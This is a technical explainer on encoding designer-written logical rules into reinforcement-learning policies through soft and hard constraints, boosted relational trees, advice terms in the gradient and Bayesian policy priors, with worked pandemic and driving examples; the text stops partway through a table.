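# Building Designer-Specified Logical Rules into Reinforcement-Learning Policies

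## Policies, rules and kinds of guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This usually takes many trials, and the basic method does not prevent the agent from trying, or settling on, actions that its designers would have ruled out from the start. Designers often know something about such actions in advance and can write it as an if-then rule, such as "if a shop is open, do not lock it down". Researchers build such rules into the agent's behaviour in two main ways. One treats the rule as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief about good behaviour that reward and data can partly override. The other constrains each step of learning, aiming to keep behaviour within the rule throughout training.

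*Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control* (Roy, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines both in one framework, knowledge-infused policy gradients (KIPG), and tests it on a simulated city in a pandemic. A simplified version of that city is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### States, actions and rewards

Each week the city's agent observes a state s, which includes which shops and workplaces are open, how many people are in hospital, and how many have tested positive. It then takes an action a. The simulator of Roy and colleagues has many actions, including locking down single homes and routes, but this example uses only three: lock down the shop, raise testing, or do nothing. The city moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number r(s,a), called the reward. Roy and colleagues describe their reward in one place as fewer deaths and in another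 as fewer infections. In this example, it is minus the number of deaths that week.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities for next week's state depend only on the present state and action, so the state description must include anything from the past that still matters. A real city does not fully meet this requirement because it cannot test everybody and so never observes the true number of infected people.

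A policy π(s,a) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each week of delay. Suppose γ is 0.5, each death gives a reward of −1, three people will die this week whatever the agent does, and the deaths stop after the third week. If a lockdown now means two deaths next week and none after that, its Q is −(3 + 0.5 × 2) = −4. If extra testing means two deaths and then four, its Q is −5. If doing nothing means six and then eight, its Q is −8. Q therefore ranks the three actions even though they all have the same immediate reward of −3.

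### Scores, probabilities and the policy gradient

The policies at issue here rarely store probabilities directly. They assign each action a score, ψ(s,a), and a softmax (also known as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution) turns the scores into probabilities:

π(s,a) = exp(ψ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(ψ(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b, so the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 100 to every score does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The table starts from scores of 2, 1 and 0. Its last two columns show how a rule against lockdowns might lower the lockdown score to −1 or remove the action.

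| Action | Score ψ | exp(ψ) | Probability | Lockdown score at −1 | Lockdown removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock down the shop | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Raise testing | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 26.9% |

Learning means changing the scores so that expected reward, written ρ, goes up. If the scores depend on a list of adjustable parameters θ, the agent needs to know how ρ responds to a small change in θ. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the formula that most later work uses, the policy gradient theorem:

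∂ρ/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [∂π(s,a)/∂θ] · Q(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s. The formula multiplies the effect of a change in θ on each action's probability by how good that action is, then adds up the results over all actions and states, weighting each state by d(s). Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula contains no derivative of d(s), so the agent can estimate the gradient from the states it visits.

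In the example, treat the three scores in one state as the parameters. The formula then reduces to d(s) · π(s,a) · [Q(s,a) − V(s)], where V(s) is the average of Q under the current policy, about −4.60. Leaving out the common factor d(s), the push on the lockdown score is +0.40, on testing −0.10 and on doing nothing −0.31. Reward alone thus drives the lockdown score upwards, and keeps doing so for as long as lockdowns save lives. A rule against lockdowns has to hold against that pressure. (Some methods drop θ and follow the gradient of the score function itself, the functional gradient; Bagnell and Schneider were already searching for policies in this way in 2003.)

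### Rules in first-order logic

First-order logic builds statements from predicates, which name a property or a relation and become true or false once particular objects fill their places. In the notation of Roy and colleagues, sopen(State, Shop) is true when that shop is open in that state. State and Shop are variables and stand for any state and any shop. The rule about open shops then reads:

lockshop(State, Shop) :- sopen(State, Shop), −1

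The sign ":-" means "if", with the action on its left and the condition on its right. The rule pushes the action towards the target score ω, here −1; a negative target means "avoid". Because the variable Shop occurs on both sides, the rule applies only to the shop that is open. A condition can have several parts joined by ∧ ("and"), and each added part narrows it. One condition in the pandemic study is same(State, Res, Shop) ∧ pin(State, Person, Home) ∧ hin(State, Home, Res), which holds when a shop lies on the same route as a residential neighbourhood where somebody is at home.

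Logicians call a rule that names particular objects a ground rule. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) gives an example from a video game, "if the player is to the right of the ball, move left." Its condition divides the game's states into those where the player is to the right of the ball and all others. One rule with variables can replace many ground rules. In a city with 20 shops, each open or closed, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The single rule about open shops forbids something in every combination except the one where all the shops are closed, and it still applies if a twenty-first shop is added.

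Logic entered reinforcement learning for this reason. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea, called relational reinforcement learning, to work by Džeroski and colleagues in 2001. In *Non-Parametric Policy Gradients*, Kersting and Driessens (2008) explain that a fixed list of features poorly describes a world in which the number of objects and their relations vary. They trained one relational policy to stack any of ten blocks on any other, with some help from expert demonstrations. After visiting fewer than 8,000 states, it solved 99% of test cases drawn from about 54.3 million. The program learned its logical conditions itself, but a designer who writes rules by hand can also cover many cases with a few rules.

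A rule that applies too broadly can be dangerous. Roy and colleagues define an open shop as one not under lockdown, so the condition of their rule against shop lockdowns is true whenever a lockdown would have any effect. If enforced without exception, the rule would prevent all shop lockdowns. The two-rule version of their method adds `lockshop(State, Shop) :- ph(State, Person), +1`, which favours locking shops when people are in hospital. The variable `Shop` does not appear in that condition, so the rule applies to every shop in the city. Read as plain logic, it applies when even one person is in hospital, although Roy and colleagues explain it as applying when many are.

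### Soft rules, hard rules and the missing zero

A soft rule shifts the policy, but reward or data can outweigh it. Lowering the lockdown score from 2 to −1 cuts the probability of a lockdown from 66.5% to 9.0%, but the policy gradient can then raise that probability again. According to *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), a strong enough reward also overrides a well-known penalty for letting a neural network drift from its earlier parameters, and safe behaviour can then degrade without limit.

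A hard rule is one that the policy must never break, whatever the reward. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes such a rule as a function g(s,a) that equals 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. It allows only policies that give forbidden actions zero probability, which together form the feasible set.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places existing methods on a continuum from hard to soft constraints. It recommends hard constraints where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision, but notes that they require accurate models and constraint problems that have a solution, and that they lead to somewhat conservative behavior. Soft constraints suit preferences and recoverable errors. Keeping shops open for the sake of the economy seems like a preference, and Roy and colleagues treat it as a soft constraint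 in the combined method.

A softmax with finite scores cannot enforce a hard rule. The exponential of any finite number is positive, as *Reconciling the Discrete-Continuous Divide* (2021) observes, so every action keeps some probability. With K actions and a gap of Δ between the highest score and the forbidden action's score, that probability is at least exp(−Δ)/K. Fixing the lockdown score at −1 leaves the 9% in the table. Fixing it at −10 leaves about one chance in 82,000, so over 100,000 such decisions the agent would have about a 70% chance of locking the shop down at least once.

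To make an action's probability exactly zero, the designer can remove the action from the softmax, which is equivalent to giving it a score of minus infinity. The designer can also add a shield, a component that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, or replace the softmax. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced a function that picks the probability distribution closest to the scores, and that distribution often contains exact zeros. But for scores of 2, 1 and 0, it puts all the probability on the lockdown. Sparsemax gives zeros only to low-scoring actions, so a rule must still lower the forbidden action's score far enough for its probability to reach zero.

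### Rules about sequences

Each rule so far has concerned one action in one state. Other rules concern order or duration, such as never keeping a shop shut for more than three weeks running, or raising testing before reopening. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) mentions linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, as one way to write safety constraints that draw on human knowledge.

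A designer can often turn a rule about a sequence into a rule about single actions by adding memory to the state. Wachi and colleagues prove this for budgets, where costs are never negative and their total must stay below a limit. Tracking the remaining budget and requiring each step's cost to fit within it is enough to enforce the limit. For example, if a city allows three weeks of lockdown a year, the state would include the number of lockdown weeks left, and the rule would become "if none are left, do not lock down".

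A rule that looks only one step ahead can also become impossible to satisfy. Anisimov and colleagues label an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. An action can pass this test and still bring the agent to a state where every action fails it, so no policy can satisfy the rule there. To avoid this, the designer has to forbid the earlier action as well.

### What a guarantee can cover

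The statement that a policy obeys a rule leaves several things open, and the methods differ on all of them.

A rule can be enforced at every step or only on average. Many methods limit the expected number of violations. If the rule forbids locking down an open shop, the limit might be an average of one such lockdown a year. A policy that locks down no open shops in nine years out of ten and ten in the remaining year meets that limit. Wachi and colleagues contrast such limits with constraints that must hold at every step with probability 1, which are safer but usually reduce reward.

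A limit on average cost can still bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state if the designer chooses the cost well. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, over T+1 steps, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the probability of any unsafe step is at most that expected number. Discounting later steps by a factor γ weakens this guarantee by an amount of order δT(1−γ), unless the designer tightens the limit to compensate.

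Guarantees also differ in whether a rule holds throughout training or only once learning has converged. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, methods that limit an expected total typically aim for safety after convergence, while those with step-by-step constraints typically cover training too. This difference matters when the agent learns in a live city rather than a simulator. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of a guarantee that covers training. The agent draws a finite set of plausible models of its surroundings and keeps to the constraints in all of them. The proof of safety throughout learning holds with high probability and under regularity conditions, so it does not guarantee that the agent will never violate a constraint.

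Guarantees also differ in which states they cover. A constraint imposed on recorded data binds the policy in the recorded states, but its behaviour in other states depends on how the learned scores generalise. *SafeAdapt* certifies safety within the distribution of its demonstration data, and in small grid worlds it can list every state that has an unsafe action. Its definition of safety also covers only greedy use, where the agent always takes the top-scoring action. If testing scores 1.1, lockdown 1 and doing nothing 0, a greedy agent never locks the shop down, but an agent that samples from the softmax of these scores does so 40% of the time.

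All of this assumes that the rule is right and that the agent reads the state correctly. If the city's register lists an open shop as closed, the condition sopen is false, and even a perfectly enforced hard rule does not protect the shop. The rule may also be wrong or out of date. Roy and colleagues warn that infusing knowledge in response to a brief, unusual event, such as a rally, may do more harm than good, because the policy change carries forward to later decisions. Data can correct a mistaken or outdated rule if it is soft and its weight is not too high, but a hard rule stays in force until somebody changes it.

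A method can enforce a rule without finding the best policy the rule permits. In the example, a ban on lockdowns lowers the best available Q from −4 to −5, but an agent that responds to the ban by doing nothing also obeys it and ends up at −8. Cai and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating Q-values while considering only permitted future actions converges to the best values attainable under the rule, because each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates by a factor of γ. The proof covers exact updates, which neural networks only approximate. The guarantee for policy gradients is weaker even without a rule, since Sutton and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves.

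## Boosted policies and advice in the gradient, 2008 to 2015

The earlier table of scores for the example city covers only one state. A policy needs a score for every action in every state, including states the agent has never visited, so the scores have to come from a function. This is usually a formula with a fixed list of features and an adjustable weight for each. In 2008, Kersting and Driessens replaced that formula with a sum of small decision trees. The program learns the trees one at a time, fitting each to numbers it calculates from its data. Designers can insert their rules by using them to change those numbers, as Phillip Odom and three colleagues did in 2015.

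### Boosting and the functional gradient

Boosting builds one accurate predictor out of many crude ones. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives the example of an email filter. A test for the phrase "buy now" misses most spam but does better than guessing. A boosting algorithm finds one such test, gives more weight to the emails it got wrong, finds another that does well on the reweighted emails, and repeats. The final filter takes a weighted vote of the tests.

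Several researchers noticed around 2000 that this procedure is a kind of gradient descent. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) developed the idea into gradient boosting. For each training example, the program calculates how the prediction should move to reduce the error. It then fits a small regression tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number) to these values and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. Each round changes the whole function, so the direction of change is a functional gradient.

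Kersting and Driessens applied this to the scores of a softmax policy. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set the score ψ(s,a) to zero everywhere, so that all actions are equally likely.
2. Choose a starting state and run some episodes with the current policy.
3. For each visited state, and for every action possible there, calculate the functional gradient f(s,a), the rate at which expected reward rises with that score.
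4. Fit a regression tree to these values by least squares.
5. Multiply the tree by a step size η, add it to the score, and go back to step 2.

After m rounds the score is ψ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₘ, where each Δ is a tree times its step size. The number of parameters grows during learning, which is why Kersting and Driessens call the method non-parametric policy gradients.

Step 3 requires the derivatives of the softmax. Raising the score of action a changes the probabilities in that state at these rates:

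∂π(s,a)/∂ψ(s,a) = π(s,a) · (1 − π(s,a))

∂π(s,b)/∂ψ(s,a) = −π(s,a) · π(s,b), for any other action b

Probabilities in other states do not change. The probability of action a rises at the same rate as the combined probability of the other actions falls, and this rate is close to zero when π(s,a) is near 0 or 1. The quantity f(s,a) is the sum, over all actions, of the rate of change in each action's probability multiplied by that action's value Q.

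For example, the city's three actions (lockdown, testing and doing nothing) have Q-values of −4, −5 and −8. All scores start at zero, so each action has probability 1/3. The derivative of an action's probability is then 2/9 with respect to its own score and −1/9 with respect to each other score. The gradient for the lockdown score is (2/9)(−4) + (−1/9)(−5) + (−1/9)(−8) = 0.56. It is 0.22 for testing and −0.78 for doing nothing. If the tree reproduces these gradients exactly and the step size is 1, they become the new scores.

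| Action | Q | Probability before | Gradient, first round | Probability after | Gradient, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock down the shop | −4 | 33.3% | +0.56 | 50.5% | +0.45 |
| Raise testing | −5 | 33.3% | +0.22 | 36.2% | −0.04 |
| Do nothing | −8 | 33.3% | −0.78 | 13.3% | −0.41 |

The average value of the policy's choices in this state rises from −5.67 to −4.89. The Q-value of testing has not changed, but it is now slightly below that average, so the gradient for testing turns negative in the second round.

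Without the negative cross terms, a program would use only π(1 − π) · Q. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it would calculate −0.89, −0.92 and −0.66. It would lower the score of the worst action, doing nothing, by the least, so that action would gain on the other two.

A fitted tree only approximates the gradient, because it sorts the examples into leaves and predicts the average in each leaf. If two visited states share a leaf, with lockdown gradients of 0.56 and −0.16, the tree adds 0.20 in both, which moves the second score in the wrong direction. It also adds 0.20 in every unvisited state that reaches the same leaf, which is how the policy generalises. Kersting and Driessens expect the fitted tree to point in roughly the right direction given enough examples, and rely on later trees to correct overshooting.

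### Trees that test relations

A fixed formula treats each feature as contributing independently to the score. A designer can add features for combinations, but the number of combinations grows very quickly, and it is infinite in a world of objects and relations. A boosted policy introduces only the combinations that prove useful as its trees are learned. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions with a number attached, much like a designer's rule.

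Kersting and Driessens used TILDE, a tree learner whose tests are logical queries with variables, built from predicates that somebody has to supply. A tree that scores the lockdown of a shop might first test whether some residential neighbourhood lies on the same route as the shop. On the "yes" branch, a further test could check whether anybody is at home in that same neighbourhood. The "no" branch cannot refer to the neighbourhood, because the search has found none. TILDE grows a tree from the top down, trying refinements of the current query, such as adding a condition or replacing a variable with a particular object, and keeping the one that best separates high gradient values from low ones.

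Using variables can make a policy much shorter. In *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains* (2011), Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues used a task in which no tower of blocks may stay more than three high. The best policy fits in one sentence: put a block on the table if nothing is on it and at least three blocks are under it. Without variables, a policy for 25 named blocks would have to represent 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 different towers of four. They trained their relational trees on problems with 5 to 15 blocks and tested them on 25. Boosted trees without variables scored below 0.35 throughout on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with the expert, so they were left out of the paper's graph.

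### The ten-block test

Kersting and Driessens ran their main experiment on the block-stacking task, in which a single policy has to place any of ten blocks on any other. About 55.7 million states are reachable, of which 1.44 million already satisfy the goal, and the shortest solution takes 3.9 moves on average. The agent received a reward of 1 if it reached the goal in the fewest possible moves and 0 otherwise. Random play earns that reward only about 1.3% of the time, so 10% of the episodes the agent learned from were expert demonstrations.

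The boosted policy reached its 99% success rate after about 2,000 episodes, counting only solutions in the fewest possible moves. It outperformed three versions of an earlier relational system that learned values instead of a policy and had the same help from the expert. The ten runs differed mainly in when performance began to rise sharply. Problems with short solutions came first, followed by those with longer ones. The test covers only one kind of goal, and the demonstrations make it hard to tell how well the agent would have learned from reward alone. Kersting and Driessens also ran the algorithm with ordinary numerical trees on a robot in a corridor with an exit at each end. The robot learned to go left in the left half and right in the right half.

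By the time it reached 99%, the block-stacking policy consisted of about 500 trees. A person can read one tree, but the score is the sum of all 500, so it is hard to tell by reading them whether the policy obeys a given rule. Later versions have the same drawback. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2024) credits the 2008 method with laying the foundation for boosted trees in reinforcement learning, and extends it beyond discrete actions and softmax policies. Its trees beat neural networks in grid worlds with categorical features but lost to them on most Atari games played from raw memory contents. The paper lists the unbounded growth of the ensemble as a limitation. Gradient boosting remains uncommon in reinforcement learning, and *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) calls it underexplored, although *Policy as Data* (2026) again builds a softmax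 policy's scores from boosted trees, one per batch of data.

### Adding the designer's rules to every gradient

*Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning* (Odom, Khot and colleagues, 2015) addresses systematic errors in training data. If the drivers in a training set habitually run stop signs, a program that imitates them will learn to do the same. More examples from the same drivers won't correct the error, but a person who knows better can supply a rule.

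Their method learns from labelled examples, without any reward. For a policy, each example is a state labelled with the action a demonstrator took. The program uses the boosted imitation learner of Natarajan and colleagues to raise the log-probability of the demonstrated actions. The functional gradient is simpler than the one for reward. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so the softmax derivatives above reduce to 1 − π for the demonstrated action and −π for every other action. Both cases can be written as I − P, where P is the current probability of an action and I is 1 if the demonstrator took it and 0 if not.

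A rule in this system has a condition, a preferred label and an avoided label. For each example and label, n_t is the number of applicable rules that prefer the label and n_f is the number that avoid it. In a film-genre example from Odom and colleagues, one rule prefers "action" to "horror" for films with Michael Bay, and another prefers "comedy" to "action" for films with Will Arnett. If a film involves both men, one rule prefers "action" and the other avoids it, so n_t − n_f is 0 and only the data influence that label. All rules have equal weight, so the designer cannot give one precedence.

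To bring the rules into learning, Odom and colleagues changed the quantity that the program maximises. The ordinary log-likelihood of an example x with label y is the logarithm of exp(ψ(x,y)) divided by the sum of exp(ψ(x,y′)) over all labels y′. They added a cost c inside the sum:

log [ exp(ψ(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(ψ(x,y′) + c(x)) ], with c(x) = −λ · ψ(x) · (n_t − n_f)

Here ψ(x) is the current score of the label whose gradient the program is calculating, and λ sets the strength of the rules. The cost is negative when the score and the rules agree in sign and positive when they disagree. Because c(x) is the same for every y′, the factor exp(c(x)) comes out of the sum, and the expression becomes

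log P(y|x) + λ · ψ(x) · (n_t − n_f)

Differentiating with respect to ψ(x) gives the value that the next tree has to fit:

I − P + λ(n_t − n_f)

Suppose the policy gives "stay in lane" a probability of 0.5 in a state where the demonstrator changed lanes. The data alone contribute 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which would lower that action's score. One rule in favour of staying, with λ = 1, adds 1, so the total is +0.5 and the score goes up.

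Rochery and colleagues, whose work Schapire describes, had already put human judgement into the boosting objective. Their expert writes down an estimated probability p for each example, and the program pays a penalty, with weight η, for the distance between its own probability P and p. Differentiating that penalty gives a push of η(p − P), which shrinks to zero as the model approaches the expert's estimate. The push from Odom's rules stays constant however high the score already is. In exchange, the designer states only a preference and never has to supply a number for how likely an action should be. (*Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients with Upper Confidence Bound for Relational Bandits*, a 2021 paper, treats Odom's term as a special case of a prior on the scores.)

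### Why a head start wears off

A more obvious way to use a rule is to write it into the first tree, then refine the policy with later trees fitted to the data. Odom and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the later trees fit the data better by undoing the advice.

Suppose a rule favours staying in lane in a certain group of states, but the demonstrator stayed in only 20% of them. Suppose also that the only choice is whether to stay, all these states fall in one leaf, and the step size is 1. Without rules in the gradient, the average gradient for the score of staying is 0.2 − P, where P is the policy's current probability of staying. This is negative whenever P is above 20%, whatever the initial score. If the first tree sets the score to 3, staying becomes 95% likely, but each later tree lowers the score.

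| Use of the rule | Start | After 5 trees | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% | 23% | 20% |
| First tree only | 95% | 50% | 28% | 21% |
| Every gradient, λ = 1/3 | 50% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Every gradient, λ = 1 | 50% | 91% | 97% | 99.7% |

*Probability of staying in lane when the demonstrator stayed 20% of the time.*

The head start only delays the outcome, by about five trees. When the rule is in every gradient, the average push is 0.2 − P + λ, which reaches zero at P = 0.2 + λ. For λ = 1/3, the policy settles at 53%, a compromise between the rule and the data. For λ = 1, P would have to reach 120%, which is impossible, so the score keeps rising.

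The rule is therefore soft only while λ is small. Once λ is 1 or more and no other rule opposes it, contrary examples slow the rise of the score, but no number of them can reverse it. This is useful if the demonstrator is wrong, but the program will learn a wrong rule just as firmly.

### The driving test

Odom and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of a five-lane highway, where a driver can stay in lane, move left or move right. The training data were 10,000 decisions by a driver who chose badly in certain kinds of state, for example by always driving in the left lane. The test data were 10,000 decisions by a second driver, who drove correctly. The advice was to stay in the current lane unless cars were ahead, and it applied to 55.3% of the training examples. The figures are averages over five runs.

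| Use of the advice | Agreement with the correct driver |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Starting model only | 52.2% |
| Every gradient | 96.0% |

The program may have copied its teacher well despite the 52.5% result, since the teacher and the test driver often disagreed. Advice in the starting model had no visible lasting effect, as expected from the calculation above after enough trees.

The improvement to 96.0% shows that advice in every gradient can overcome a consistent bias in the data, but not that the method can distinguish good advice from bad. The test driver drove correctly and the advice described correct driving, so a policy that followed the advice was bound to score well. Wrong advice would have moved the policy away from the test driver through the same mechanism, and Odom and colleagues left the effect of faulty advice to later work. They measured agreement in states that the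 test driver had reached, but a policy that drives by itself makes some mistakes, which can lead it into states that this driver never visited. The test also did not count collisions or violations of the rule.

In another of their experiments, the effect of advice in the starting model largely survived training. The program labelled regions in microscope images of fruit-fly nerve tissue, after the experimenters had deliberately corrupted some of the membrane labels. Accuracy was 69.3% without advice, 91.6% with advice in the starting model and 99.1% with advice in every gradient. These models had only five trees, so training had few steps in which to undo the initial advice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because models with simpler features also had five trees, and advice at the start raised their accuracy only from 68.6% to 68.8%.

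In another test, the program had to pick out mitochondria after training on labels that only separated the inside of cells from the outside. Using advice in every gradient raised overall accuracy from 91.6% to 99.4% because the program got better at rejecting other objects, but accuracy on mitochondria fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

### The weight α, and what the formula leaves open

Odom and colleagues also write the gradient with a single weight α between 0 and 1, but their text and pseudocode apply it differently. The derivation in the text gives α(I − P) + (1 − α)(n_t − n_f), so a large α gives more weight to the data. The pseudocode multiplies the data term by 1 − α and the advice term by α. Their later remark that a large α makes the model rely too heavily on the advice fits the pseudocode.

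With α = 0.75, the rules count a third as much as the data on one reading and three times as much on the other. In the example above, this difference determines whether the policy settles at 53% or keeps moving towards 100%. Odom and colleagues report good results for α between 0.25 and 0.75, and because that range is symmetrical about 0.5, the claim holds on either reading. More extreme values are ambiguous. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (2018), an extended version by Odom and Natarajan, keeps the form in which α multiplies the data and uses α = 0.9 in one set of experiments. *Knowledge-based Refinement of Scientific Publication Knowledge Graphs* (2023) also sets λ = (1 − α)/α, as in the original text. Anyone who reuses the formula should check in the code which term α multiplies.

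The formula came from imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, advice can change either the policy's scores or the values Q. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that changing Q can cause. In a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, the researchers raised the Q-value of going up whenever the player was on a ladder. The agent got stuck climbing down so that it could climb up again, because the inflated value made being on a ladder attractive in itself. A term like Odom's changes only the scores of actions in states where the rule applies, so if Q still comes from reward alone, the rule gives the agent no reason to seek out those states.

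Odom and colleagues offer no theorem about how well the finished policy obeys its rules, and they list a theoretical understanding of the update as future work, as Odom and Natarajan did again in 2018. The table above assumes that a tree can isolate exactly the states in which the rule applies. Natarajan and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of three and about eight leaves, and a tree that small may have to average states covered by a rule with states that are not. Nothing checks the rule after training, so in states unlike any in the training data, the policy's behaviour depends on which leaves those states reach. Even in the most favourable row of the table, the policy leaves its lane about once in every 300 decisions after 20 trees.

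## Bayesian priors over whole policies, from 2010

The formula of Odom and colleagues pushes scores up or down, but the designer never states how likely any particular policy is to be the right one. A Bayesian method starts with that statement. The designer gives every policy π a probability p(π), which is high for policies that follow the rules and low or zero for those that do not. This distribution is the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with data D to give the posterior:

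p(π|D) ∝ p(π) · p(D|π)

The likelihood, p(D|π), is the probability of the data if π is the right policy. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all policies makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because a policy covers every state, the designer can express a belief about the whole of it, such as "it is short" or "it never locks down an open shop". (The soft version of KIPG puts its prior on the scores of individual actions instead.)

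### What the update guarantees

When the agent compares two policies, the sum cancels, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one policy than under the other. The formula implies two exact guarantees.

A policy with prior probability zero also has posterior probability zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. A designer can therefore impose a hard rule by giving zero prior probability to every policy that can break it. This includes every softmax policy with finite scores, since its probabilities never reach zero. An agent that averages the remaining policies also obeys the rule, because each of them gives the forbidden action zero probability. No amount of data or reward can restore an excluded policy, even if the designer excluded it by mistake.

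A policy that breaks the rule can become more probable than one that follows it, provided its prior probability is positive. Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the rule-following policy, and each episode's data are twice as probable under the rule-breaking one. The odds are 99 to 64 after six episodes and 99 to 128 after seven, which gives the rule-breaking policy a probability of 56%. After ten episodes its probability is 91%. Raising the prior odds delays this only in proportion to their logarithm, so even odds of a million to one are reversed at the twentieth episode. If both policies predict the data equally well, the odds stay at their prior value however many episodes the agent sees.

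### Priors that favour simple controllers

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues studied agents that cannot observe the full state but sometimes see an expert act. The agents' policies are finite-state controllers, which are made up of internal nodes. Each node has its own probabilities for the actions, and each observation moves the controller to another node. The prior allows infinitely many nodes but favours controllers that mostly use a few. To build it, the researchers took an existing prior over models of the world, which treats actions as inputs and observations as outputs, and swapped the inputs and outputs.

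The agent must learn how the world works and what the expert's policy is. Doshi-Velez and colleagues weighted each pair of a world model and a policy by the product of the model's prior, the policy's prior, and a factor that increases with the reward the policy earns in that world. The agent can therefore learn about the world from the expert's actions and about good policies from its own exploration. The method recovers the true posterior in the limit of many samples, but only if some world model has non-zero probability under both priors. A designer who excludes too many policies can violate that condition.

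They tested three versions on ten problems with between 2 and 16,321 states. The version that alternates between sampling policies and sampling world models had the highest final reward on nine. On a problem about tracking a beach ball, the other two versions ended with rewards of 0.11 and 0.14, against 0.20 for a similar learner that ignored the expert. This does not quite fit the paper's conclusion that expert data never reduce performance. The policy prior also helped without an expert. In a grid world with irrelevant coloured squares, a learner without the prior inferred many hidden states to account for the colours. A learner that preferred worlds with simple policies found a good policy faster. The best policy was simply to go east until reaching a wall, then south.

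*Bayesian Policy Search with Policy Priors* (Wingate, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) uses reward as the evidence. The posterior is proportional to p(π) · exp(V(π)), where p(π) is the policy's prior probability and V(π) is its expected total reward. The program explores this posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random search. It proposes a change to the current policy, estimates the new policy's value by running it, and computes the ratio of the new product p(π) · exp(V(π)) to the old one. If the proposals are symmetric, it accepts any change with a ratio above 1 and accepts others with a probability equal to the ratio.

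V appears once in this formula, not once per episode, so running more episodes makes the estimate of V more accurate but doesn't add evidence against the rule. Prior odds of 99 to 1 balance an advantage in total reward of ln 99, about 4.6, however long the agent trains. The strength of a soft rule also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, an advantage of 0.46 on the old scale is enough to balance the same odds.

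In a maze experiment, a prior that favoured moving north, the useful direction, sped up learning, while one that favoured south severely hurt it. Wingate and colleagues then put a prior on the preferred direction, so that the program could learn which direction to prefer. This version began about as slowly as one with no preference and ended almost as well as the one with the correct preference. They also compared four increasingly structured priors on a harder problem, steering a simulated snake robot through a maze. Only the prior that combined a finite-state controller with reusable sequences of movements produced a run that completed the maze within 10,000 steps of inference.

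None of these priors contains a hard rule, since Wingate and colleagues assume that every policy has positive probability. Even a soft rule may not affect the final choice, because the prior only influences which policies the search visits, and the program returns the one with the highest value. A designer could make a rule hard by giving every policy that breaks it a prior probability of zero. The acceptance ratio for those policies would then be zero, so a search that started from a permitted policy would never move to a forbidden one, even if it stopped too early to represent the posterior well.

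### Policies generated by a grammar

A prior over controllers with a few nodes captures little about what the controller does. To capture more, Wingate, Diuk and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional Policy Priors*, borrowed ideas from computational linguistics, where a probabilistic grammar generates sentences from parts. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, used such a grammar to generate policies that look much like a designer's rules.

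The agent plays games on grids, where a state is the content of every cell and an action is a click on one cell. Each small program tests one condition, such as whether the cell to the right of the click is empty. A policy joins these conditions with "and", "or" and "not" into a formula h(s,a), which equals 1 if the agent may take action a in state s and 0 if not. The agent chooses uniformly at random among the actions with h = 1. Each group of conditions joined by "and" amounts to an if-then rule that permits a click.

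The grammar builds a program through a series of random choices, and the program's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. The program starts either at the clicked cell or at some cell with a given value, with probability ½ each. It then moves to another cell or stays put, again with probability ½ each, and so on. The published probabilities give the following priors for three programs in a game with four possible cell values.

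| Condition | Calculation | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| The clicked cell is empty | ½ · ½ · ½ · ¼ | 1 in 32 |
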